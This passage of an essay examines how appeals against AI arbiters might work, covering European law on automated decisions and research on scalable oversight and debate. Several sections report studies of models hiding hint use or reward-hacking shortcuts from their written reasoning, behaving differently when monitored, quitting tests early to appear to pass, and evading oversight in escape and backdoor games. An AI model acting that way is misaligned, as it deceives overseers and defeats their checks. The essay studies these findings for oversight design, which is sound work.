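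The Dutch have had a milder version of this with traffic fines. Legal firms charged no fee unless they won, and the state reimbursed the costs of successful cases. Parliament limited the reimbursement from January 2024 to remove the financial incentive. One appeal court ignored the limits because it thought they might be discriminatory. The Procurator General appealed in the interest of the law, and the Supreme Court upheld the limits in 2025. The limits presumably discourage some good cases as well as bad ones, since a driver with a small fine may not find a lawyer any other way.

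In the model, a fee could restore the range in which people appeal wrong decisions but not right ones. For a $200 loss, any fee between $20 and $120 would do this. If the council refunds the fee to winners, the range widens to about $22 to $300, because people with good cases expect to get their money back. The fee would have to rise with the amount at stake, or it would not deter a company with $10,000 to gain. It would also have to be lower for people who can't spare $50, and the council would then have to check who qualifies.

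Courts also filter appeals, for example through leave to appeal, in which a judge decides whether a case deserves a full hearing. According to a document of the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament, parliament created a filter because the Supreme Court faced a growing number of appeals, some of them hopeless. The resulting law, published in the Staatsblad (2012), lets the court turn away an appeal that clearly can't succeed or in which the appellant clearly has too little interest. "Too little interest" would be a bad test for C, whose own loss is small even though the rule harms thousands of people.

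In France, the Cour de cassation closed 4,300 appeals in 2024 without giving specific reasons, three in ten of its decisions (Ministère de la Justice, 2025). Nearly half of the appeals it admitted to full consideration succeeded. This suggests that screening appeals this way removes many weak cases, but it doesn't show how many strong ones are also removed. The losing parties may not be able to tell whether theirs was one of them. *Dutch Supreme Court often gives no reasons for rejected appeals, data show* (NL Times, 2026) reported that the Dutch court gave no substantive explanation for 571 of the 976 appeals it rejected in 2025, which legal experts criticised.

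Filters run by people also become impractical when there are too many appeals. If agents file 100,000 appeals a day and a person spends ten minutes on each, the council needs about 3,800 full-time staff just to decide which ones to hear. Grouping similar claims would greatly reduce that number. If software finds that the 100,000 appeals challenge 300 different rules, a staff of about 70 could spend an hour on each rule. The council would hear one or two lead cases on each rule it agreed to review and apply the result to the other appeals against that rule.

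Grouping appeals by rule helps the council see how widely people feel a rule's effects, as with 10,000 complaints about the fly-beneath rule. The council should count people rather than filings, since a delivery company could have its agents file thousands of appeals. It shouldn't treat the count as proof that a rule is wrong, because a good rule about late payment would also annoy many people.

The lead case may again leave someone out. C may be content if the drones stop at ten in the evening, but a neighbour who works nights needs quiet at noon. If C's agent agrees to a curfew on behalf of the group, the neighbour is in the same position as C was at the start. Under the *Devlin* exception, a group member who had objected could appeal against the result. The software should also keep unusual complaints separate when it sorts them, and people should check a random sample of its groups, because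 a complaint in the wrong group may never reach a person.

Arbiters could prevent some of these appeals by asking the council first. In 1991 France let ordinary courts ask the Cour de cassation for an opinion on a question that is new, seriously difficult and likely to arise in many disputes. The Cour has three months to answer while the case is paused, and its opinion doesn't bind the court that asked. Administrative courts already had a similar procedure, and Rudloff counted nine uses of it in a little over three years. An arbiter that recognised the airspace question as new could make a temporary ruling for A and B and refer the rule to the council. The council could then invite comments from people who live under flight paths before thousands of them had a reason to appeal.

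## European law: the right to an explanation and to a human decision

A council that hears C's appeal, or answers an arbiter's question, has to find out why the arbiter ruled as it did. European law goes further than most in requiring operators to explain their machines' decisions. Many people assessed by a machine can demand an explanation, put their case to a human and contest the result. Legislators designed these rights with credit checks and job applications in mind rather than courts, and they assumed that someone can discover a machine's real reasons.

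### Article 22

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, governs the use of personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

A machine may still decide if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Two people could therefore agree to let a machine settle their dispute if the loser can get a human to intervene.

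The right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR is a weak form of appeal. The human comes from the organisation that used the machine, and the article sets no standard of review. Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, so an organisation might also try to avoid it by having a person approve each result.

### When a score counts as the decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. To predict whether people will repay, SCHUFA groups them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked to see the data it held on her and to have some of it erased. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

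The state of Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act, and OQ challenged the refusal in an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether producing a score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if lenders rely heavily on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, so the score largely determines the outcome. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, customers would have no way to get an explanation, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.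 The CJEU also read Article 22 as a ban in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it, so producing such a score is unlawful unless an exception applies.

The ruling helps an appellant because a human signature is no longer enough to show that a human made the decision. If arbitrators approve nearly every draft an AI writes, the losing party can argue that the draft was the decision. The quality of the drafts would be no defence, because the court asked how much influence the score had, not whether it was accurate.

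That influence is harder to prove. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. A losing party has only the file from its own case, which can't show a pattern across almost all cases, and the American Arbitration Association has not published the edit rate, which would help.

It is also unclear whether the ruling applies when the same institution drafts and signs a decision, since the court was worried about the gap between two companies. Hamburg's data protection commissioner read the ruling more broadly. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the commissioner compared credit agencies to AI systems that prepare decisions for others.

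The CJEU also held that a regulator's decision on a complaint is subject to full judicial review. SCHUFA had argued that the Wiesbaden court could check only whether the commissioner had handled OQ's complaint properly. Under the ruling, someone whose complaint about an automated decision is rejected by the regulator can have a judge examine its substance.

### What an explanation must contain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

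This explanation evidently did not describe the assessment that had lost her the contract. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough. The agency added nothing, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said she needed the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation against other people's results.

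The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much an explanation must contain, whether it must let the person check its accuracy, and what happens when a company claims trade secrecy. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A formula alone isn't enough, nor is a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how much different data about them would have changed the result.

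The court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The same process applies to other people's data. Austria could not keep a law that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

The word "actually" is the most useful part of the judgment for someone appealing against an AI arbiter, because a plausible account of how the system could have reached its result doesn't satisfy the test if the system reached it in another way. The secrecy ruling also helps, because an appeal body could examine the arbiter's instructions and similar rulings even if the operator won't show them to the parties. But CK's case took more than five years from the first court ruling to the CJEU's answer, and an arbiter could have decided millions of cases in that time.

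Both judgments also protect only the individual whose data the machine has processed. A building company can't use these rights, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. C probably can't either, because C's name and address don't appear in the drone dispute between A and B. Even CK could ask only why the agency had rejected her, not why it used that rule for everyone.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It classifies as high-risk those that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. The category also includes systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, where the outcome has legal effects for the parties. It excludes software that only anonymises judgments or assigns administrative tasks.

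The Act does not ban machine judges outright. Its preamble states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", but a preamble only guides interpretation. Article 14, the binding provision on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias. For some biometric identification, the Act requires two people to confirm a match separately, but it does not require this for a judgment.

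The Act exempts some systems that perform only preparatory tasks, but a vendor would struggle to claim this exemption for a drafting tool that applies the law to the facts. In SCHUFA, the CJEU was reluctant to treat a step as preparatory when it largely determines the outcome.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a right to an explanation. A person can ask whoever used a listed high-risk system to explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not depend on the decision being fully automated, so it still applies when a human signs the decision. A claimant who suspects that an arbitrator delegated the work to an AI could ask what the AI did. But the right belongs only to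 a person subject to the decision, which probably excludes C.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A European court that buys a drafting tool in December 2026 has almost a year before the Act's oversight requirements apply to it. It is less clear whether the right to an explanation is also postponed, because it is in a different chapter but depends on the high-risk classification.

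### Whether the duty to give reasons rules out machine judges

Some lawyers think that existing law already limits automation more strictly than either regulation. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that giving reasons is part of what makes a judgment binding. According to the abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), a court's authority depends on a case-specific justification that a human judge has written and can defend. On this view, AI may support a decision but not replace the human reasoning behind it.

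De Oliveira draws on *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a defendant in Wisconsin objected to a sentence partly informed by a secret risk score. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores, with written warnings, but not to let them determine the sentence. Under this ruling, as under the SCHUFA ruling, the outcome depends on how much the human relied on the score.

De Oliveira also argues that statistical systems can't supply proper reasons because they produce correlations. This describes risk scores well, but it is less convincing for language models, which can write an opinion about a particular builder, contract and missing order. The argument that a human must be able to defend the reasons is stronger, because it would apply however good the opinion was.

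But judges' clerks have long drafted opinions, and few people think those judgments lack authority. Their authority seems to depend on the judge understanding the draft and adopting it. An appeal court could test this by asking the judge to answer the losing side's best argument without help from the machine. If the judge couldn't, the ruling would breach the duty to give reasons. This rule would be strictest where the machine reasons better than the judge, which is also where its help is most useful.

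Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human"), bases a similar limit on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from EU law. Article 6 guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. It does not say that the judge must be human, presumably because its drafters in 1950 did not imagine any other kind. The European Court of Human Rights has not yet had a case about an AI judge, but it requires judges to consider the parties' arguments properly, which Farooqui doubts a machine can do.

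Under Farooqui's proposed right, human officers could either make final decisions or "superintend" them. The second option could permit machine arbiters under a human council, depending on how many rulings each person superintends. Farooqui also cites the researcher Reuben Binns, who warns that the human must be able to question and override the machine rather than have only a nominal role.

One of Farooqui's objections is that an algorithmic judge could not explain itself in accessible language. Language models now give such explanations fluently, so it is more useful to ask whether those explanations are true.

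### Evidence that stated reasons are not always the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the decision. Researchers have studied faithfulness mostly through the chain of thought, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. The chain of thought is the closest thing to a record of the model's deliberation, though it differs from a judicial opinion, which an arbiter would write for the parties.

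In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave models questions that included hints about the answer. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned using the hint only about one time in four. In the other cases, a reader would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had prompted it.

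That model is old, but newer evidence suggests that training can make the problem worse. Models in training sometimes earn a high score through a shortcut, such as tampering with a test instead of solving the task. In one small training run at Google, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

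Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, talk of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty probably made the model mention shortcuts less.

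This was one small run, and its tasks were not legal disputes. But the same pressure could easily arise in adjudication, where opinions are written to satisfy a reader. If an operator trains its arbiter to avoid reversals, and the council reverses rulings whose reasons mention factors it objects to, the arbiter may learn to omit those factors while still acting on them. A council that wants the arbiter's working to be honest would do better to keep that working out of the training and judge the arbiter on its results.

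Models also need to write out their reasoning less than they did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

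AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

The trend will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models which predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. The study's measures are imperfect, but it concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

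A 40-minute mathematics problem is perhaps comparable to a modest legal question. An arbiter that can settle such a question without writing out its reasoning could write its opinion afterwards, to support a result it had already reached. The opinion could still be true, but a reviewer who finds a flaw in it can't assume that the flaw caused the ruling.

Written reasoning is still worth reading. Naru News also describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that quit tests early so that it would appear to have passed. A monitor given only the model's actions caught this 60 per cent of the time, and one also given its reasoning caught it 95 per cent of the time. A council should therefore ask for the arbiter's reasoning as well as its opinion, but treat reasoning that shows no problems as weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

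### Judges also write their reasons afterwards

One could reply that human judges are no different. Appeal judges commonly vote before assigning someone to write the opinion, and the judges in the war-crimes experiment did not mention the sympathy that influenced them.

On this view, a legal opinion is meant to state a rule and show that the rule justifies the result, not to report what the judge was thinking. Lawyers can examine whether the rule is consistent with the statute, whether the evidence supports the findings and whether the rule would produce absurd results elsewhere, all without knowing how the judge came to write the opinion. If later arbiters follow the published text, that text is the precedent, and a disreputable origin doesn't make a good rule bad.

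This reply is strong where precedent spreads through citation. It is weaker where one model decides all the cases, because the model may keep relying on the factors that actually determined its earlier decisions rather than the rule it wrote down, and its opinions could give a different plausible reason each time.

Motives also matter when the law forbids them. If an arbiter favours the company that pays for it, a sound opinion does not remove the bias, because an impartial arbiter might have written an equally sound opinion for the other side. The parties need to know whether the bias changed the result, which they can find out without trusting anything the arbiter writes.

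### Changing one fact

The method for finding a model's unwritten rule, changing one fact at a time and rerunning the case, can also check a stated reason. Suppose an arbiter refuses to pay a builder for extra work, and gives as its only reason that the owner never ordered the work in writing. The reviewer can then make these changes one at a time:

| Change to the file | Result if the stated reason is the real one |
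|---|---|
| Add a written order | Builder wins |
| Replace the owner, a large developer, with a family | Owner still wins |
| Have the builder pay the arbiter's fee instead of the owner | Owner still wins |
| Reword the builder's statement without changing its content | Owner still wins |

Because a model's answers vary, the reviewer should run each version of the case perhaps 20 times. If the owner wins 19 of the 20 original runs and 18 of the 20 with a written order, the missing order probably did not decide the case. If the owner wins only six of the 20 after the fee changes hands, the reviewer has found a factor that affected the result and that the opinion left out.

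Anthropic's hint experiment used the same logic, comparing answers with and without the hint. The method also fits the CJEU's suggestion that a person could learn how different data would have changed the result. It suits machines much better than people, because a model can decide the same case afresh hundreds of times in an afternoon. No judge can decide a case twice with a fresh mind, so Klerman and Spamann needed 61 judges to test eight versions of one car accident.

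An arbiter may have two sufficient reasons for a ruling, for example that the builder had no written order and also claimed too late. Removing either one alone wouldn't change the ruling, so the reviewer would have to remove both. Changing one fact can also change what the arbiter infers about others, since a written order is evidence that the owner knew about the work. The operator also has to keep the exact version and settings that produced the ruling, or the reviewer will be testing a different arbiter.

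The arbiter might also realise that it is being tested. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports AISI's finding that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them. Real files with small changes, mixed in with ordinary cases, should be harder for the arbiter to spot than invented disputes.

The appellant should be able to choose some of the facts to change, because an operator would naturally choose changes that make its arbiter look principled. But an appellant with unlimited reruns could search for a wording that happens to win and then present it as proof of arbitrariness. The council could let each side name ten changes in advance and then rerun the case itself with each one.

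### Predicting other rulings

A reviewer can also check whether the stated rule predicts the arbiter's decisions in other cases. The Vienna court's expert wanted to do this using a year of other people's scores.

Suppose the arbiter has decided 100 disputes over extra work, and its stated rule is that builders get paid only if they have a written order. The results might look like this:

| | Owner won | Builder won |
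|---|---|---|
| No written order (70 cases) | 68 | 2 |
| Written order (30 cases) | 24 | 6 |

The rule predicts 74 of the 100 results correctly, fewer than the 92 that someone would get right by always guessing that the owner wins. In 68 cases the builder had no written order and was refused, and any one of those refusals would look well reasoned on appeal. The problem appears only among the builders who had a written order, most of whom lost anyway.

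The comparison doesn't yet prove bias, because some of the 24 may have done the work badly or claimed too late. People should read those cases before accusing the arbiter of anything, which would take only a day or two now that the reviewers know which ones to read. If the files are confidential, the council could follow the procedure from the Dun & Bradstreet ruling by looking at the other rulings itself and deciding how much to show the builder.

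An arbiter could pass this test and still follow a bad rule. The fly-beneath ruling might correctly predict the outcome of every later airspace dispute, because the arbiter applies exactly the rule it wrote. The council would learn more by changing a fact. It could add to A and B's file that someone sleeps directly below the lower lane, and run the dispute again. If the arbiter still rules that the drones fly beneath, it gives no weight to the people on the ground, although this appears nowhere in its opinion. But the council would first have to think of adding the sleeper, and such facts get harder to think of as the disputes and the reasoning become less familiar to reviewers.

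## Experiments in which people review reasoning they could not produce

Reviewers who can't think of the right fact to change could get help from another AI system, which might find the relevant page in a long file or argue against the ruling. Researchers have tested both kinds of help in experiments where they knew the right answers, and the help worked best when reviewers could check it.

### Law students with an AI assistant

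Stanford researchers have tested the tool they built with Los Angeles Superior Court for checking default judgments. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) covers suits by companies that buy old debts. Only 6 per cent of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond, so hardly anyone points out errors in the company's papers. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, such as whether the company sued in time and can prove that it owns the debt.

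The researchers first had assistants recheck 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 per cent, a serious defect should have prevented judgment. In 10 per cent, the court should have awarded less, and 32 per cent contained errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. The assistants took about 14 minutes per case. At that speed, reading each of the 30,000 requests the court can receive in a year once would take 7,000 hours, the work of four to five full-time reviewers. The court's staff could probably have found many of these errors with more time.

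For each requirement, the tool searches the file and copies the relevant passages. A program confirms that each passage appears in the documents. A language model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the passages, which the reviewer can open on the original page.

In the experiment, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Chance determined who got the tool. Students who had it were right more often, by 5.3 percentage points on the average requirement, and took 26 per cent less time. The gains varied a good deal:

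| Requirement | Correct without the tool | Correct with it | Reduction in errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Request matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 5% | 24% |

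The tool helped most where students had to search many pages for one fact. It hardly changed their accuracy in judging whether the request matched the original claim, where they already knew which two documents to compare. On that requirement, students with the tool were slightly less accurate than the tool alone. But they caught 94 per cent of the excessive requests, compared with 61 per cent for students without it, and wrongly rejected a few more good requests.

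Proving ownership takes more reasoning, because the reviewer has to follow the debt through each sale. Students caught only half of the six defective cases, with or without the tool, and the improvement in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. With the tool, they missed one more bad address than without it. Students using the tool caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had got right, which is consistent with automation bias.

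These students had a checklist, and they had more time and much less experience than court staff. They used the tool for only a few hours, which is too short to show whether people stop checking it. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

### When the reviewer can't check the helper

A wrong recommendation did limited harm in this experiment because the student could open the cited page and check. Worledge and colleagues chose citations because earlier research had found that people rely more on bad advice when it comes with free-form explanations and less when it comes with evidence they can verify.

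Unreliable help can still be useful. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports that people who chatted with an error-prone model while working on difficult tasks did substantially better than the model alone, and also better than they had done without it.

But suppose an AI arbiter rules against a builder because of a statistical analysis of 3,000 delayed projects, and the council's own AI reports that the analysis is unsound, for equally technical reasons. The reviewer can't settle the dispute by checking a source and can only decide which AI to believe. The council could plant errors in other rulings and measure how often each AI is right about them. The results could give it good reason to trust one AI over the other, but it would then be certifying its own AI instead of reviewing the ruling.

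### How a debate works

Debate tries to reduce a hard question to one that the reviewer can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't judge directly. It has four steps:

1. Two AI systems see the same question and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
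4. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether Bob is right about the passport service, and doesn't need to compare every destination.

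Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. They treat the claim as something to test, since it may be true of only some subjects.

They also give a mathematical reason for optimism. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question *q* after her statement *x* and Bob's reply *y*. Alice can be sure of winning if

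∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that she can make a statement to which Bob has no winning reply. Without Bob, a judge limited to quick calculations could only check answers that come with a short proof. If the debaters play perfectly over many rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

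Suppose an arbiter awards a builder $412,000 after adding up 2,000 invoices, and a second AI disputes the total. The arbiter gives separate totals for the first and second thousand. The judge checks that they add up to $412,000, and the challenger picks the half it thinks is wrong. They divide that half the same way, and after 11 rounds they are arguing about one invoice, which the judge can read.

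### The first experiments with language models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read and quote from the story, which the judge could not read, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions it.

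| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because persuasiveness increased more for the side with the right answer. When they made a lone consultant more persuasive, judges became less accurate. An arbiter's opinion is closer to consultancy than to debate, so this is a good argument for having an opponent argue against every ruling.

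But the judges in this experiment lacked a text that would have let them answer most of the questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested weaker models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the debaters had no hidden text, judges who read a debate did little or no better than judges who answered the question themselves.

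Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to an appeal from a ruling. When the AI argued alone, it convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When it faced an opponent, judges were much better at noticing wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### What newer experiments found

Human judges seem to gain from debate even without a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy made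 no significant difference.

That is a real improvement, but an error rate of 42 per cent would still be too high for a court. Accuracy was highest, at 65.3 per cent, when the researchers combined several people's answers in a weighted vote. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar judges, a minority that was right gave in more often than a minority that was wrong. The opposite happened in diverse panels. A council might therefore do better if its members had different backgrounds and voted before they talked.

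Debates helped AI judges less consistently. After reading them, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. A council that let a cheaper model judge most of its debates could not assume that results from human judges would apply to the model.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why results vary. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of the five combinations of models, and in those the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism instead of testing it.

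Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but a council could test both conditions before hearing any appeals. In the same experiments, one independent critique gave most of the benefit and further replies added nothing measurable, so a court could attach a critique to each ruling under review without staging a full debate.

An adversarial format may not suit the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. But two systems that are trying to agree may settle on the same mistake, and then neither has a reason to point it out.

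### Training against the judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model learns to please its reviewers during training. The researchers rewarded the model whenever a weaker judge accepted its solution to a mathematics problem. The judge's approval kept rising, but after a while the share of correct solutions fell. When they added a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

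The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. Appeal courts have page limits for similar reasons, but 150 words is very little for a criticism of a long judgment.

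### As the gap in ability widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to stop it. They measured strength with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 11.

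With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for catching a hidden traitor in the party game Mafia, 10 per cent for finding a backdoor in computer code and 9.4 per cent for stopping a simulated escape. All four rates fell further for stronger systems.

The estimates allow for a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59 per cent of the time.

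Debate did best because stronger judges were more accurate and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. But these judges were AI models, and the experiment assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, which two copies of the same arbiter might not do.

### Arguments too long to check

The judge in the invoice dispute read only a tiny part of the calculation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little a judge needs to read in general. In their "cross-examination", one debater writes down every step of a calculation and the other points to a single faulty one. If the calculation has *s* simple logical steps, the judge needs to read at most

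log₂ *s* + 3

bits, or yes-or-no pieces of information. For a million steps this is about 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the disputed step, one gives its claimed result and two give the inputs.

This depends on the challenger finding the faulty step. A dishonest debater can prevent that by breaking an easy question into many hard ones. Suppose the arbiter argues that the lower drone lane is safe, using 500 claims about wind, batteries and traffic. The challenger may be confident that the conclusion is wrong but unable to identify the false claim, and the arbiter may not know which one it is either. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in debates between people before anyone tried to solve it in theory.

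In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a different task for the challenger. The arbiter, as "prover", still divides its argument into smaller claims, but the challenger, as "estimator", only gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that it thinks is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and debate that claim in the same way. If the prover has hidden a flaw that even it can't locate, it won't reliably find a wrong probability, so it will lose on average. The estimator doesn't need much more computing power than the prover.

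Some correct arguments lose too. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each claim has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90 per cent chance, but at 99 per cent each, this falls to 37 per cent. Nobody can estimate probabilities that finely, so the procedure rejects arguments that depend on such small differences. This seems acceptable for a council, because a rule that depends on the difference between 99 and 99.9 per cent may be good enough to settle one dispute but is a poor candidate for binding precedent.

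A mathematical proof supports the procedure, but the proof covers an idealised debate and does not show that people or current models would behave as it assumes. The first version of the main theorem also defined a stable argument incorrectly, and three of the researchers later found and fixed the error.

### Disputes with no agreed answer

These experiments all measure accuracy by comparing the judge's decision with an answer that the researchers already had. Many legal questions have such an answer, including whether a debt buyer sued in time, but the question of who should have rights to low airspace doesn't. If two AI systems argue honestly for different rules, neither is lying, so the judge can't use the claim that lies are easy to refute to decide who should win. The judge may prefer the better advocate, which is the weakness of Volokh's persuasion test.

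*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions and reached the conclusion in its title. If the council uses two copies of one model, the side that the model prefers will therefore tend to be argued more persuasively. The council could use a different model for each side, then swap the models' sides and hear the debate again.

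Debate could still help a lot with C's problem. Unlike A and B, a critic that wins by finding any serious fault in the fly-beneath rule has a reason to mention C's bedroom, and it may think of the people under the lane even if the council doesn't. If the critic mentions them, the council would know that it still has to decide how much their sleep matters.

A council also has to watch the reasons that a debate produces. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that a debater can keep winning while choosing true statements that serve another purpose. The effect may be small in each round but can add up over many.

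This matters for precedent, where the reasons govern later cases. Suppose a builder rightly loses because the work was defective and because nobody ordered it in writing. A debater that favours property owners could win on the missing order alone. The result would be correct, but the precedent would count against thousands of builders who did good work without a written order. The council should therefore treat the wording of the rule as a separate question and let the critic propose a narrower rule.

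### Proofs that nobody has read

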